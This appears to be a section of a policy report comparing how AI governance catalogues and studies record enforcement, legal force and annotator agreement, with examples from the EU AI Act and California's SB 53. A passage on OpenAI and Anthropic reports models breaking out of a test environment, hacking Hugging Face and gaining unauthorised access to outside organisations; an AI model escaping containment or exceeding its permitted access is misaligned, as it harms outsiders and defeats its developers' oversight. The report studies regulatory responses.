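A list of options that leaves out enforcement makes the options look more alike than they are. A compulsory disclosure portal backed by heavy fines is a different policy from one with no penalties, and a legislator will have to choose between them. The omission is understandable, though, because nobody has adopted the measures yet.

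### AGORA's incentive tags

AGORA's tags for "incentives for compliance" cover rewards as well as penalties. For example, Arnold and colleagues describe a tag for access to business opportunities, which applies when a document gives commercial advantages to those who comply or withholds them from those who don't. These advantages range from preferred access to public contracts to the right to do business at all. The codebook's example is a rule that public bodies should try to spend a set percentage of their AI contract money with certified enterprises.

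These tags help a researcher find laws with penalties or rewards, but each tag is only true or false, so a $500 fine is recorded the same way as a fine of 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A spending target that public bodies must "try to achieve" is also recorded the same way as the loss of a licence, which could close a company.

When annotators divide a law into segments, they can also separate a duty from its penalty, because legislators often put the two in different parts. In the AI Act, the duty to report serious incidents is in Article 55 and the fines for providers of general-purpose models are in Article 101. Annotators tag each segment without following cross-references, so a tag for fines would apply to Article 101 but not to Article 55. The record for the whole document then combines the tags from all its segments. A reader can see that the Act contains an incentive somewhere,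 but not which duties it supports.

AGORA's record of the Act has only one incentive tag. The Act provides for fines and also lets the European Commission have a model withdrawn from the market. Withdrawal seems to fit the definition of the business opportunities tag, so either the record is missing a tag or annotators read that definition more narrowly than its wording suggests.

It is also hard to tell from a catalogue when a measure can be enforced. The Emerging Technology Observatory gives each document the status "Proposed", "Enacted" or "Defunct", and "Enacted" includes documents that have yet to take effect. The AI Act became law in 2024, but the Commission couldn't fine a provider of a general-purpose model until August 2026. The same status and incentive tag would have been correct on both dates.

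### A score from 0 to 3

In 2026 a contributor to an online forum scored 21 governance instruments against 29 kinds of risk. The instruments included the AI Act, NIST's risk framework, a declaration by governments and the safety policies of several AI companies. The scale had four points:

- 0: the instrument does not mention the risk.
- 1: it acknowledges the risk but has no operative provisions on it.
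- 2: it contains specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices.
- 3: it backs such provisions with audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body.

The 609 scores averaged 0.64. After the author grouped the risks into eight categories, 58% of the results were 0, 30% were 1, 10% were 2 and 2% were 3. Nearly all the 3s belonged to the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The author concluded that most AI governance acknowledges risks without acting on them, and that its biggest gap is enforcement.

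The average score is a poor measure of enforceability. Suppose one law deals with a risk thoroughly and has penalties, so it scores 3, while the other 20 instruments ignore the risk and score 0. The average for that risk is 3 ÷ 21, or about 0.14. If all 21 instruments only mention another risk in their preambles and score 1 each, its average is 1, so the risk with an enforceable law gets the much lower average. Adding another voluntary declaration to the sample could also lower the overall average without any change in the law.

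The scale also combines how detailed a provision is with whether anyone can enforce it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more capable models, scores 2.3 for alignment and control, while the AI Act scores 1.3. The policy may well be more detailed on these risks, but Anthropic can rewrite it, unlike the Act.

That 2.3 is also hard to reconcile with the study's report that no corporate instrument scored 3 on any individual risk. If none did, no corporate average could be higher than 2. Either some corporate instrument did score 3, or the category scores aren't simple averages.

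Only one person did the scoring, so there is no evidence of how often a second reader would agree. The results are probably most sensitive to the line between 1 and 2. If a second reader gave a 2 to a third of the categories scored 1, the average would rise by about 0.1, which is a large change for such a low average. The excerpts and reasoning behind the scores are published, so readers can check them. A check would probably confirm that few instruments have penalties behind them, because that finding depends on a small number of fairly clear cases, but it might not confirm the figure of 0.64.

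### Recording each provision

Schwab and colleagues do not use a single score in their August 2026 study, which covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. None of these jurisdictions hosts a frontier developer, so their governments have to regulate models that foreign companies build, and it matters a great deal whom their rules can reach.

One catalogue lists 101 instruments and 144 public bodies that issue or administer them. For each provision, it records who owes the duty and how strongly it is worded. For reporting duties, it also records the recipient, the event that triggers a report, the deadline and the consequence of not reporting. A separate record for each body shows whether it has enforcement powers, limited powers or only an advisory role. A reader can therefore trace a duty from the company that owes it to the body that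 could punish a breach.

Before recording any provisions, the researchers put each document through eight steps:

1. Identify the jurisdiction.
2. Check whether the document defines general-purpose AI or a recognised kind of it, such as generative AI.
3. Check whether it is a strategy, action plan or white paper, which can skip the next step.
4. Check whether it directs an identified actor to do something.
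5. Look for provisions in the study's four areas that respond to risks specific to general-purpose AI.
6. Exclude documents that have expired or that governments have withdrawn or wholly replaced.
7. Assign a legal tier.
8. Decide whether the document is in scope.

A document has to pass step 2 or step 5, but not both. Loss of human control over AI and substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always count at step 5, because narrow AI systems don't pose these risks. For other risks, a provision has to act on the risk, not just mention it as background. A law written for all technologies can qualify if it targets a harm such as voice cloning and expressly extends its rules to AI-generated material.

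The test excludes some well-known documents, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. The Convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, but it defines AI in general and mentions neither of the two special risks. Schwab and colleagues also leave out court rulings, most voluntary industry commitments and everything on defence or national security. Governments often don't publish their defence rules, so a researcher couldn't tell whether a rule was secret or didn't exist.

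The table gives the test for each of the four areas and one finding about enforcement.

| Area | What counts | A finding about enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | A duty to assess risks that could disrupt a whole sector or plausibly lead to a serious incident | Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require the assessor to share the result with a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | A duty to test a system or check a claim about it, if the text states what the evaluator must examine | Only 6 of 136 provisions are in binding law |
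| Prohibitions, monitoring and detection | Bans, and arrangements for noticing breaches | 56% of the 127 prohibitions don't specify how anyone would detect a breach |
| Serious incident reporting | A duty to notify someone after serious harm has occurred | 19 of 27 provisions have no stated consequence for failing to report |

Every instrument also has a legal tier: hard law, soft law, strategy or non-binding text (which includes bills). The tier depends on formal legal status, while another field records the wording of each provision. This separation is useful because most of the 94 provisions that use "must" or similar language are outside hard law. Provisions that use "should" are also distinguished by whether the issuing body has enforcement powers. If a bank regulator with those powers and a ministry without them published the same advice, only the regulator's version would count as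 enforceable soft law.

### What a confirmed absence is worth

The researchers treated a search as complete only after they had examined every class of source and an outside expert had reviewed the results without adding another instrument. If they couldn't complete a search, they recorded the coverage as uncertain. A government checking whether its neighbour has a reporting duty can learn more from these records than from an empty cell in an ordinary inventory.

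Most of the dataset's 205 confirmed absences must describe individual instruments that lack a particular kind of provision, rather than gaps in national law. Twenty jurisdictions and four areas allow at most 80 combinations, and even the study's coverage table, which gives several places within countries their own rows, has only 25 empty cells.

The study may also be wrong about some absences. Its text lists Taiwan among the jurisdictions with nothing on evaluation, but its coverage table shows a Taiwanese instrument in that area, so one of the two must be wrong. Schwab and colleagues accept that a search with more resources could overturn some of their negative findings.

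### How much of the law is binding?

Of the 382 provisions the researchers found, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU (26) and Brazil (18) have more than half of these, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments have converged on the subjects they address but not on the legal force of their rules.

The number of provisions is a poor guide to a country's power over developers. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions, of which 12 are binding. All 12 are in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. South Korea has 16 provisions, but it is the only jurisdiction outside the EU with binding evaluation duties that can apply to a model's developer.

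Even legal tiers are not always clear. The study counts a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts as hard law in its findings but labels it "soft law" in its reference list. The resolution is one of only three binding instruments counted toward Brazil's total, so reclassifying it could noticeably change the country's position.

Fifteen of the 20 binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, whereas nearly half of the non-binding ones do. According to Schwab and colleagues, definitions are most precise where they have the least legal effect. The lack of a definition is a problem for duties on developers, who need to know whether a law covers their models. It matters less for many other rules. For example, a court can punish someone for making fake sexual images of a neighbour without deciding whether the software was general-purpose.

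### Bans on capabilities, uses and outcomes

The study sorts prohibitions by whether they target a capability, a use or an outcome. For voice cloning, a capability ban would forbid companies to supply any system that can imitate a real person's voice, whatever the customer wants it for. A use ban might forbid cloned voices in election advertisements. An outcome ban might forbid defrauding someone with a cloned voice.

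Bans on capabilities, uses and outcomes each need a different kind of enforcement. A regulator can enforce a capability ban by testing a system before it goes on sale, but can enforce a use ban only by watching how people behave. An outcome ban applies only after someone has suffered harm, so enforcing it depends on reports and lawsuits.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 target uses, 24 target capabilities and 13 target outcomes. About half of the use bans are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. None of the prohibitions sets a capability threshold at which it would take effect, so a company couldn't tell from the text which test result would make its model illegal.

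Schwab and colleagues compare this with the international campaign for "red lines", which mostly calls for bans on dangerous capabilities. They found one prohibition on help with weapons of mass destruction and none on cyberattack capabilities. The exclusion of defence law may partly explain this gap. Governments have mostly banned AI versions of conduct that was already illegal, because the police, courts and penalties for it already existed.

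The strictest bans are often the hardest to enforce. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 have no specified way of detecting a breach. Many are in criminal laws or ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or public pressure. Conditional bans more often belong to regulatory systems with inspectors who can look for breaches. A catalogue that recorded only severity would therefore rank absolute and conditional bans in the wrong order for readers interested in enforcement.

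### Who can act on a report or a failed test?

Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. They regard a duty as unenforceable in practice if any of these elements is missing. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though France and Germany are subject to the EU's. In the other ten, the elements are often incomplete.

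| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Fine |
| Brazil's resolution on AI in the courts | Bodies within the court system | Another state body | 72 hours | Corrective order |
| India's 2026 rules for online intermediaries | Intermediaries | The "appropriate authority" | None | Loss of protection from liability |
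| South Korea's financial guidelines | Financial companies | Financial supervisor | "Immediately" | None |

This standard seems too strict, because the EU's Article 55 fails it for lacking a fixed deadline. The Commission might struggle to prove that four days was an undue delay, but it would have little difficulty proving that six months was. A missing deadline makes enforcement less certain, while a missing consequence or recipient can make it impossible. Recording the four elements separately would be better than counting a duty as complete only if it has all of them.

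Policymakers may also leave out consequences deliberately. India's AI governance guidelines propose a national incident database without the threat of penalties, so that organisations are more willing to report. This is reasonable if the government mainly wants to learn from mistakes. In a catalogue's field for consequences, the proposal would be easy to confuse with a law whose drafters forgot to include them.

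Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit, and it can't order a company to change or withdraw one. Of the 31 bodies that governments created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those four has only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

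Schwab and colleagues think governments could fix this by changing the bodies' mandates, since much of the technical capacity already exists. That would let an institute act on a dangerous result. But companies that now submit models voluntarily may be less willing to do so if a bad result could lead to a penalty, and a country without a frontier developer has few ways to require them to.

### Powers on paper and powers in practice

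The study records what a legal text provides for, but practice can be stricter. Although Japan has no hard law on general-purpose AI, an expert told the researchers that Japanese companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. In Chile, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency only recommended it.

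The researchers couldn't have learned this from the documents. They interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan, and received written reviews from experts on the other 17 jurisdictions. Similar informal pressure may exist in jurisdictions where no expert mentioned it.

A measure can also be weaker in practice than in law. The study records a body's formal powers but not whether it has the staff, money or technical skill to use them. The researchers also did not observe whether companies send reports or whether anyone reads them.

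Schwab and colleagues built their definitions and four areas partly from the AI Act, then used them to assess the AI Act alongside other laws. They acknowledge that this partly explains the EU's full coverage. A framework built from consumer protection or criminal law might have made Brazil or the United Kingdom look stronger. The finding that most testing bodies have no enforcement powers is less affected, because a body's powers don't depend on how the researchers define general-purpose AI.

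Counts of provisions can also be misleading, because the researchers normally made one record for each section of a document. A law with many short sections can therefore have more provisions than a law that puts the same duties into a few long sections. The provision records are available only on request, so the 22% figure is harder to check than the public lists of instruments and bodies.

### Why signing the EU Code does not make it binding

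Catalogues need to record a duty separately from the document that explains how to meet it, as the EU's Code of Practice shows. The AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Code describes in much more detail how to meet them, but signing it is voluntary. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

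Article 55(2) of the Act lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. Schwab and colleagues note that no such standards exist yet for general-purpose models. The 2026 Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which would have extended the code beyond its signatories.

Suppose two providers learn that their models have caused a serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, and both report it on the fourth day. Only one has signed the Code, which gives it two days to make an initial report. The Act requires both providers to report without undue delay, whether or not they signed the Code, so the legal question for each is whether it broke that duty. The signatory's missed deadline could count against it as evidence, because it had accepted that two days was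 achievable.

Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the law, without turning each commitment into a separate legal duty. Schwab and colleagues are slightly imprecise when they write that the Code "binds only its signatories", because their own legal analysis gives it a weaker effect. A catalogue could avoid this confusion by recording the legal duty, the accepted ways of meeting it and the signatories in separate fields.

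### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission can now request information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. These are upper limits, so a catalogue that lists them doesn't show the fine for a typical breach.

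A further regulation sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, including how providers must give access to their models, how the Commission selects independent experts and how a company can respond to preliminary findings. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A catalogue that recorded only the AI Act would miss these rules, which the Commission needs to impose fines that can survive a challenge in court.

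Schwab and colleagues stopped collecting material on 30 July 2026, three days before the enforcement powers applied. They recorded the AI Office as a body with enforcement powers, which was correct under their rules because these cover powers a body isn't currently using. But someone who relied on that field in July could have thought the Commission could already fine a model's provider. Recording a starting date for each power would have prevented the mistake.

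The number of fines would also be a misleading measure of enforcement. The Commission prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which the AI Office discusses a provider's practices with the provider, and to use formal powers if that is not enough. Successful dialogues could therefore improve safety without leading to fines. But outsiders can't easily tell a successful dialogue from an ineffective one, because both may end without a public decision.

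AGORA's tags and the fields used by Schwab and colleagues also do not record how many staff are available to enforce a measure. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people in the office work on AI safety. They could examine a few providers closely, but they might struggle to evaluate several models at once, especially if they also had to prepare legal cases.

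### The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic

Two difficult cases soon tested the Commission's powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

By early September the Commission had made its first reported use of the new powers, asking selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 9 October the Act's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

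Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. This illustrates what formal powers add, since an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation could only have accepted the documents or asked again.

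Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, it had announced no formal proceedings or fine.

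The main legal dispute is over the Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them, because both happened during testing. Both sides have a reasonable argument. Developers need to run dangerous tests to find out what their models can do, and heavy penalties might discourage this testing. But an exemption for all testing would exclude a stage at which models have already harmed outsiders.

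A reader would not have learned of this dispute from any of the four ways of recording enforcement. In AGORA, the exemption and the duty could be in different segments, and annotators don't connect them. The forum study's scale doesn't cover exemptions, and Schwab and colleagues list no field for them. Their records would correctly identify the provider, the AI Office and the possible fine, but not the argument that might prevent the fine.

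The cases also show that counting bans can miss conduct covered by a general duty to manage risk. Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition on cyberattack capabilities in any of their jurisdictions, including the EU. But the Commission may be able to act anyway, because the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's July announcement, which the Dutch site 1848 reposted as *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, includes cyber offence and loss of control among those risks.

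Political will is harder to record. Schwab and colleagues discuss the analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are some evidence that the Commission is willing to confront large American companies, but asking for information is much less likely to cause a trade dispute than imposing a fine of several hundred million euros.

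A catalogue that followed these cases would need to record the date and stage of each. News reports described the Commission as "investigating" both companies in October, but in December it still acknowledged only requests for information. A catalogue with a heading such as "investigations" might have counted two cases in October, although the Commission had not formally opened an investigation into either company.

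## Can two catalogues, or two annotators, be expected to agree?

Someone has to read each text in a catalogue and assign it to a category. If two readers often choose different categories, some of the apparent differences between countries or laws may come from the readers. Researchers check for this by having people classify the same texts independently and measuring how often they agree.

### AGORA's test

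Arnold and colleagues tested AGORA's tags on 21 instruments of various types from several jurisdictions. Two pairs, each with an annotator and a validator, separately tagged all 21. The members of a pair settle their differences before they finish a record, so the test compares finished records rather than first impressions. With 77 tags per instrument, each pair made 1,617 yes-or-no decisions.

The published average for agreement is 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. Scores for individual tags ranged from 0.43 to 1. Arnold and colleagues describe the agreement as variable but generally substantial.

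The test covered only tagging, so it doesn't show how often two screeners would agree on whether a document belongs in AGORA. It also predates the switch to tagging most documents segment by segment, which could have raised or lowered agreement.

### Why rare tags need a special statistic

Most AGORA tags apply to only a minority of documents, which makes agreement hard to measure. Suppose two pairs of annotators read 100 texts. Both pairs apply a certain tag to the same 2 texts, neither applies it to 90, and each applies it to 4 texts that the other doesn't tag. Their raw agreement is 0.92. But most of that agreement comes from texts that obviously don't need the tag, and two pairs who applied it at random to a few texts would also agree most of the time.

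Cohen's kappa and AC1 both correct for this with the same formula:

corrected agreement = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Kappa assumes that each pair applies the tag at random, but at its usual rate. Each pair used the tag on 6 of the 100 texts, so the probability that both would apply it to a text by chance is 0.06 × 0.06, and the probability that neither would is 0.94 × 0.94. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, which most researchers would consider poor.

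AC1 assumes that annotators guess only on difficult texts. It estimates the share of guesses from how evenly the tag divides the texts, which here gives 4 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.226. Two guesses agree half the time, so chance agreement is 0.113. AC1 is then (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

Agreement on the same decisions therefore looks poor or excellent depending on the statistic. Kappa can be very low for a rare tag even when annotators disagree on few texts, which is a good reason to use AC1 for AGORA. But AC1 rises substantially when annotators agree that a tag does not apply. In the example, the two pairs applied the tag to 10 texts between them but agreed on only 2 of those. A researcher who searched for the tag would get 6 texts from either pair's records, but 4 of the 6 would not appear in the other pair's results.

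AC1 can even be higher when an annotator ignores a tag. The right-hand column below shows the result if the first pair still tags 6 texts and the second pair never uses the tag.

| | Both pairs use the tag | Second pair never uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Texts tagged by both, by one, by neither | 2, 8, 90 | 0, 6, 94 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

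A perfect AC1 may also mean very little. If a tag applied to none of the 21 test documents and both pairs correctly left it out, its AC1 would be 1, although nobody had tested whether they would recognise it when it did apply. With so few documents, this probably happened for some of the 77 tags. Publishing the number of documents to which each pair applied each tag would solve most of these problems.

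Some of the published figures also seem to be mislabelled. Arnold and colleagues report an average Guilford's g of 91.4 and a minimum of 71.4, apparently out of 100. For yes-or-no tags, chance agreement is taken to be one half for g, so g equals twice the raw agreement minus 1. For AC1 it is never above one half, so AC1 can't be lower than g for the same tag. Yet the reported AC1 figures are lower, with an average of 0.83 and a minimum of 0.43. The numbers fit if 91.4% and 71.4% are raw agreement, because 2 × 0.914 − 1 is 0.83 and 2 × 0.714 − 1 is 0.43. If so, the figures reported as AC1 are actually g, and the true average AC1 is probably closer to 0.9.

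This would be good news for AGORA, but raw agreement of 91.4% still leaves about 139 disagreements, or between six and seven per document. The average AGORA document had about ten tags in May 2024. If the test documents were typical, about a third of the tags one pair gave a document were missing from the other pair's record.

Two catalogues or two annotators can also agree and both be wrong. DESTinY, a project on methods for reviewing evidence, simulated coders who each had an 80% chance of judging any document correctly. Two of them agreed on 67% of documents, with a kappa of 0.32. Of the documents that the first coder marked as relevant, 41% were not. When most documents are irrelevant, even a fairly small error rate leads coders to mark many of them as relevant.

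### Language models as annotators

Language models can process large numbers of laws far more cheaply than people can, but how well they do it depends on the task. Saeri and colleagues found models too unreliable to extract mitigations from documents, but more useful for suggesting which subcategory a mitigation belonged in. They compared the models' extractions with an author's, had an author accept or change each suggested subcategory, and had several authors cross-check the results. They did not publish how often people and models agreed.

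The difference between the two tasks makes sense because classification is easier to check than extraction. A reviewer can quickly judge a suggested category with the mitigation and the list of 23 subcategories in front of them. To notice a missing mitigation, they have to reread the source, which takes about as long as doing the extraction themselves. Saeri and colleagues also point out that the models were useful for classification because a person reviewed every result, so their experience is weaker evidence for letting a model classify documents alone.

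To map AGORA, the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify over 950 documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. CSET's summary does not include the agreement scores behind this choice. The current map covers more than 1,000 documents, from a snapshot of 23 March 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation study is still under way and that it uses spot-checks to find errors in the meantime.

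Six documents are very few for testing 24 kinds of risk. Hung and colleagues used the map's classifications for 684 US federal documents and found risks from interacting AI systems in only nine. At that rate, a random set of six documents would include such a risk less than a tenth of the time. Unless the team chose its test documents to include rare risks, the pilot couldn't have shown whether the model recognises them.

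The team has since replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one and rewritten the instructions to make the model less overconfident, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, learnbydoingwithsteven's summary of the April 2026 update. A shorter scale usually improves agreement, but partly by removing distinctions on which raters could disagree.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the five most-covered risks across the whole archive are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The least covered are AI welfare and rights, interacting AI systems, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm. Hung and colleagues' counts show how large the differences in coverage are among federal documents.

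| Risk | Documents that mention it, out of 684 | Documents that describe detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
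| Devaluation of human work and culture | 16 | 0 |
| Interacting AI systems | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the top and the bottom of this table is probably real, because the model would have to make hundreds of mistakes to create it. The order of governance failure, robustness and racing is much less certain, because only 16 documents separate them, about 2% of the total.

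The high ranking of governance failure is especially doubtful. The category covers the risk that rules and oversight will prove inadequate, so a document that only sets up a committee shouldn't count. On an earlier version of its results page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that the model had not interpreted the category well enough for the ranking to be reliable. The scoring rules now exclude documents that only describe governance structures, but the category still ranks second. The team also warns that the model tends to overstate coverage when a text contains governance-related language, as almost every law does. This bias makes the low counts more believable than the high ones.

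Errors in definitions can also affect the results. An appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper swaps the definitions of two categories, "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and the one for cyberattacks and weapons. This is probably only a mistake in the table, but if the model also received the swapped definitions, the 160 documents counted under fraud might actually concern cyberattacks and weapons.

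The results may also depend on the choice of model. *Reliability check on my own dataset's annotation layer*, posted in August 2026, gave several models the same definition and 100 scenes of Turkish fiction. The models judged whether the writer had turned an abstract state into a concrete physical detail. Grok found no examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash found one, ChatGPT 5.5 found 40 and Claude Fable 5 found 78. A human volunteer found nine. This was one person's small test on a literary question, so the numbers don't carry over to laws, but it suggests that categories that require inference, such as governance failure, need testing with more than one model.

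AGORA's own team is more cautious. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, it uses a language model only to draft summaries, though it may later have one suggest tags for people to review. This would save time but complicate any future agreement test, because two reviewers who start from the same suggested tags will probably agree more often, even if the tags are wrong. Mathur and colleagues, who worked with the AGORA team on a system that answers questions about the archive, think such a tool should pass sufficient quality checks before anyone uses it for high-stakes work such as policy analysis.

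### How the choice of documents shapes the findings

Even if annotators agree perfectly, their results can mislead when the documents they classify are unrepresentative. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's map has this weakness, since most of its documents are US government proposals.

The effect may be visible in the risk rankings. Racing is the fourth most mentioned risk in the federal documents Hung and colleagues studied, well ahead of privacy and transparency, but in MIT's ranking for the whole archive, privacy and transparency are in the top five and racing isn't. If documents were counted the same way for both rankings, the state, foreign and corporate documents must mention privacy and transparency much more often than racing. Those documents make up only about a third of the archive, so a more international collection might change the order further.

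Sectors show a similar pattern. National security appears in 415 of the 684 federal documents (61%), which is unsurprising given the annual defence acts. The same share would be strange in a collection of state laws, because American states don't run the armed forces.

The counts also include bills that never became law, and a bill reintroduced two years later may be counted twice. A researcher who wants to measure what companies have to do should first remove everything that is not in force.

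AGORA counts the EU AI Act as one document, so the Act's duties barely affect the totals. For example, *Comparing Apples to Oranges* notes that the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy consumption. This duty applies across the EU but could add at most one to the count for environmental harm.

The archive's categories may have an American slant too. Arnold and colleagues all worked at US institutions, and they acknowledge that this shaped the taxonomy and the early choice of documents. They expect their tags to work for other countries, but had not fully tested this. They also collect only written documents, which leaves out informal pressure of the kind experts described to Schwab and colleagues in Japan.

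The MIT mitigation taxonomy has a similar limitation on a smaller scale, since its 13 sources come mainly from the United States, the EU and the UK. A taxonomy built partly from Chinese law might well have a separate category for permission to release a model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI make developers register their models and complete security assessments before public release. Saeri and colleagues would probably file registration under governance disclosure, where they list "model registration protocols" as an example. That category fits a company that tells a regulator about its model, but not one that needs the regulator's permission to release it.

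Collections with different biases can still support each other's findings. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, the forum study that scored 21 prominent instruments by hand, found that companies' own frameworks neglect market concentration and the displacement of workers. The MIT map, drawn mostly from governmental documents, shows little coverage of the concentration of power or the devaluation of human work. Because the two studies used different texts and methods, their agreement is better evidence of neglect than either result alone, though it is still mostly evidence about documents in English.

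### One law in three schemes

Disagreement between catalogues is easiest to see when they classify the same law. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) is a good test because it combines several kinds of measure. It adds sections to the state's Business and Professions Code, Government Code and Labor Code.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the main duties. Certain developers must publish a safety framework on their website, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, which BillTrack50 puts at up to $1 million. There is also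 a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers.

The table classifies five of these measures under the OECD's ten priorities, AGORA's tags and the MIT taxonomy. The classifications are an interpretation based on each scheme's definitions, and a second reader might classify some measures differently.

| Part of SB 53 | OECD priorities | AGORA tags | MIT taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
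| Published safety framework | Disclosure; risk management | Disclosure; probably evaluation | Governance disclosure for publishing it; risk management and safety decision frameworks for its contents |
| Incident reports | Risk management, or disclosure | Disclosure | Incident reporting |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Disclosure, on a broad reading | Whistleblower reporting and protection |
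| Civil penalties | None; liability is the closest | Fines, among the incentives for compliance | None |
| Public computing plan | Less concentration of power | Government support; possibly new institutions | None |

The safety framework falls into more than one category in all three schemes because it combines risk management with disclosure, as several commitments in the EU Code do. In the MIT taxonomy, its classification depends on whether the person extracting the mitigations records it as one entry or several.

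AGORA merges measures that the MIT taxonomy keeps apart. A published framework, an incident report and an employee's warning to a regulator all pass information from a developer to an outsider, so all three could have AGORA's disclosure tag. Someone looking for whistleblower laws would have to read through everything else with that tag, whereas the MIT taxonomy has a category named for whistleblowing.

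But the MIT taxonomy would leave out the penalties and the computing plan, probably even from its unclassified items. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill that is one of the taxonomy's 13 sources, also contained civil penalties and a plan for CalCompute. No subcategory suits either measure, and none of the ten entries from that bill is among the 16 unclassified items. The team probably never extracted the two measures, because neither is a direct action to reduce a risk. The taxonomy's 98% success rate in classifying items covers only those that had already met the definition of a mitigation.

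Whistleblower protection and penalties have no clear place among the OECD's priorities. Like the AI Act's fines, the penalties don't determine who has to compensate a victim. The computing plan, CalCompute, fits better, because the OECD suggests public digital goods as one way to make power less concentrated. A reader who saw it mainly as help for startups might instead call it industrial policy.

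By this reading, SB 53 contains three kinds of measure under the OECD's scheme, four under AGORA's and five under MIT's. The totals are fairly close, but only the safety framework and the incident reports reasonably fit a category in all three schemes. Comparing totals would therefore make the catalogues look more similar than they are.

Two summaries of the same law can lead to different catalogue entries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that SB 53 "establishes" a computing cluster, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that it "calls for the development of" one. A cataloguer might record a new public facility after reading the first summary but a plan after reading the second.

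### An attempt at a common frame

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) tries to make laws comparable by describing their legal character instead of listing their measures. The researchers read each text, interviewed regulators and independent experts, and settled on 11 dimensions:

- whether the law has been adopted
- whether it is new or adapts older law
- how developed the jurisdiction's other digital laws are
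- whether it covers industry, government or individuals
- how authorities enforce it, for example through audits or continued reporting
- which sanctions they can impose
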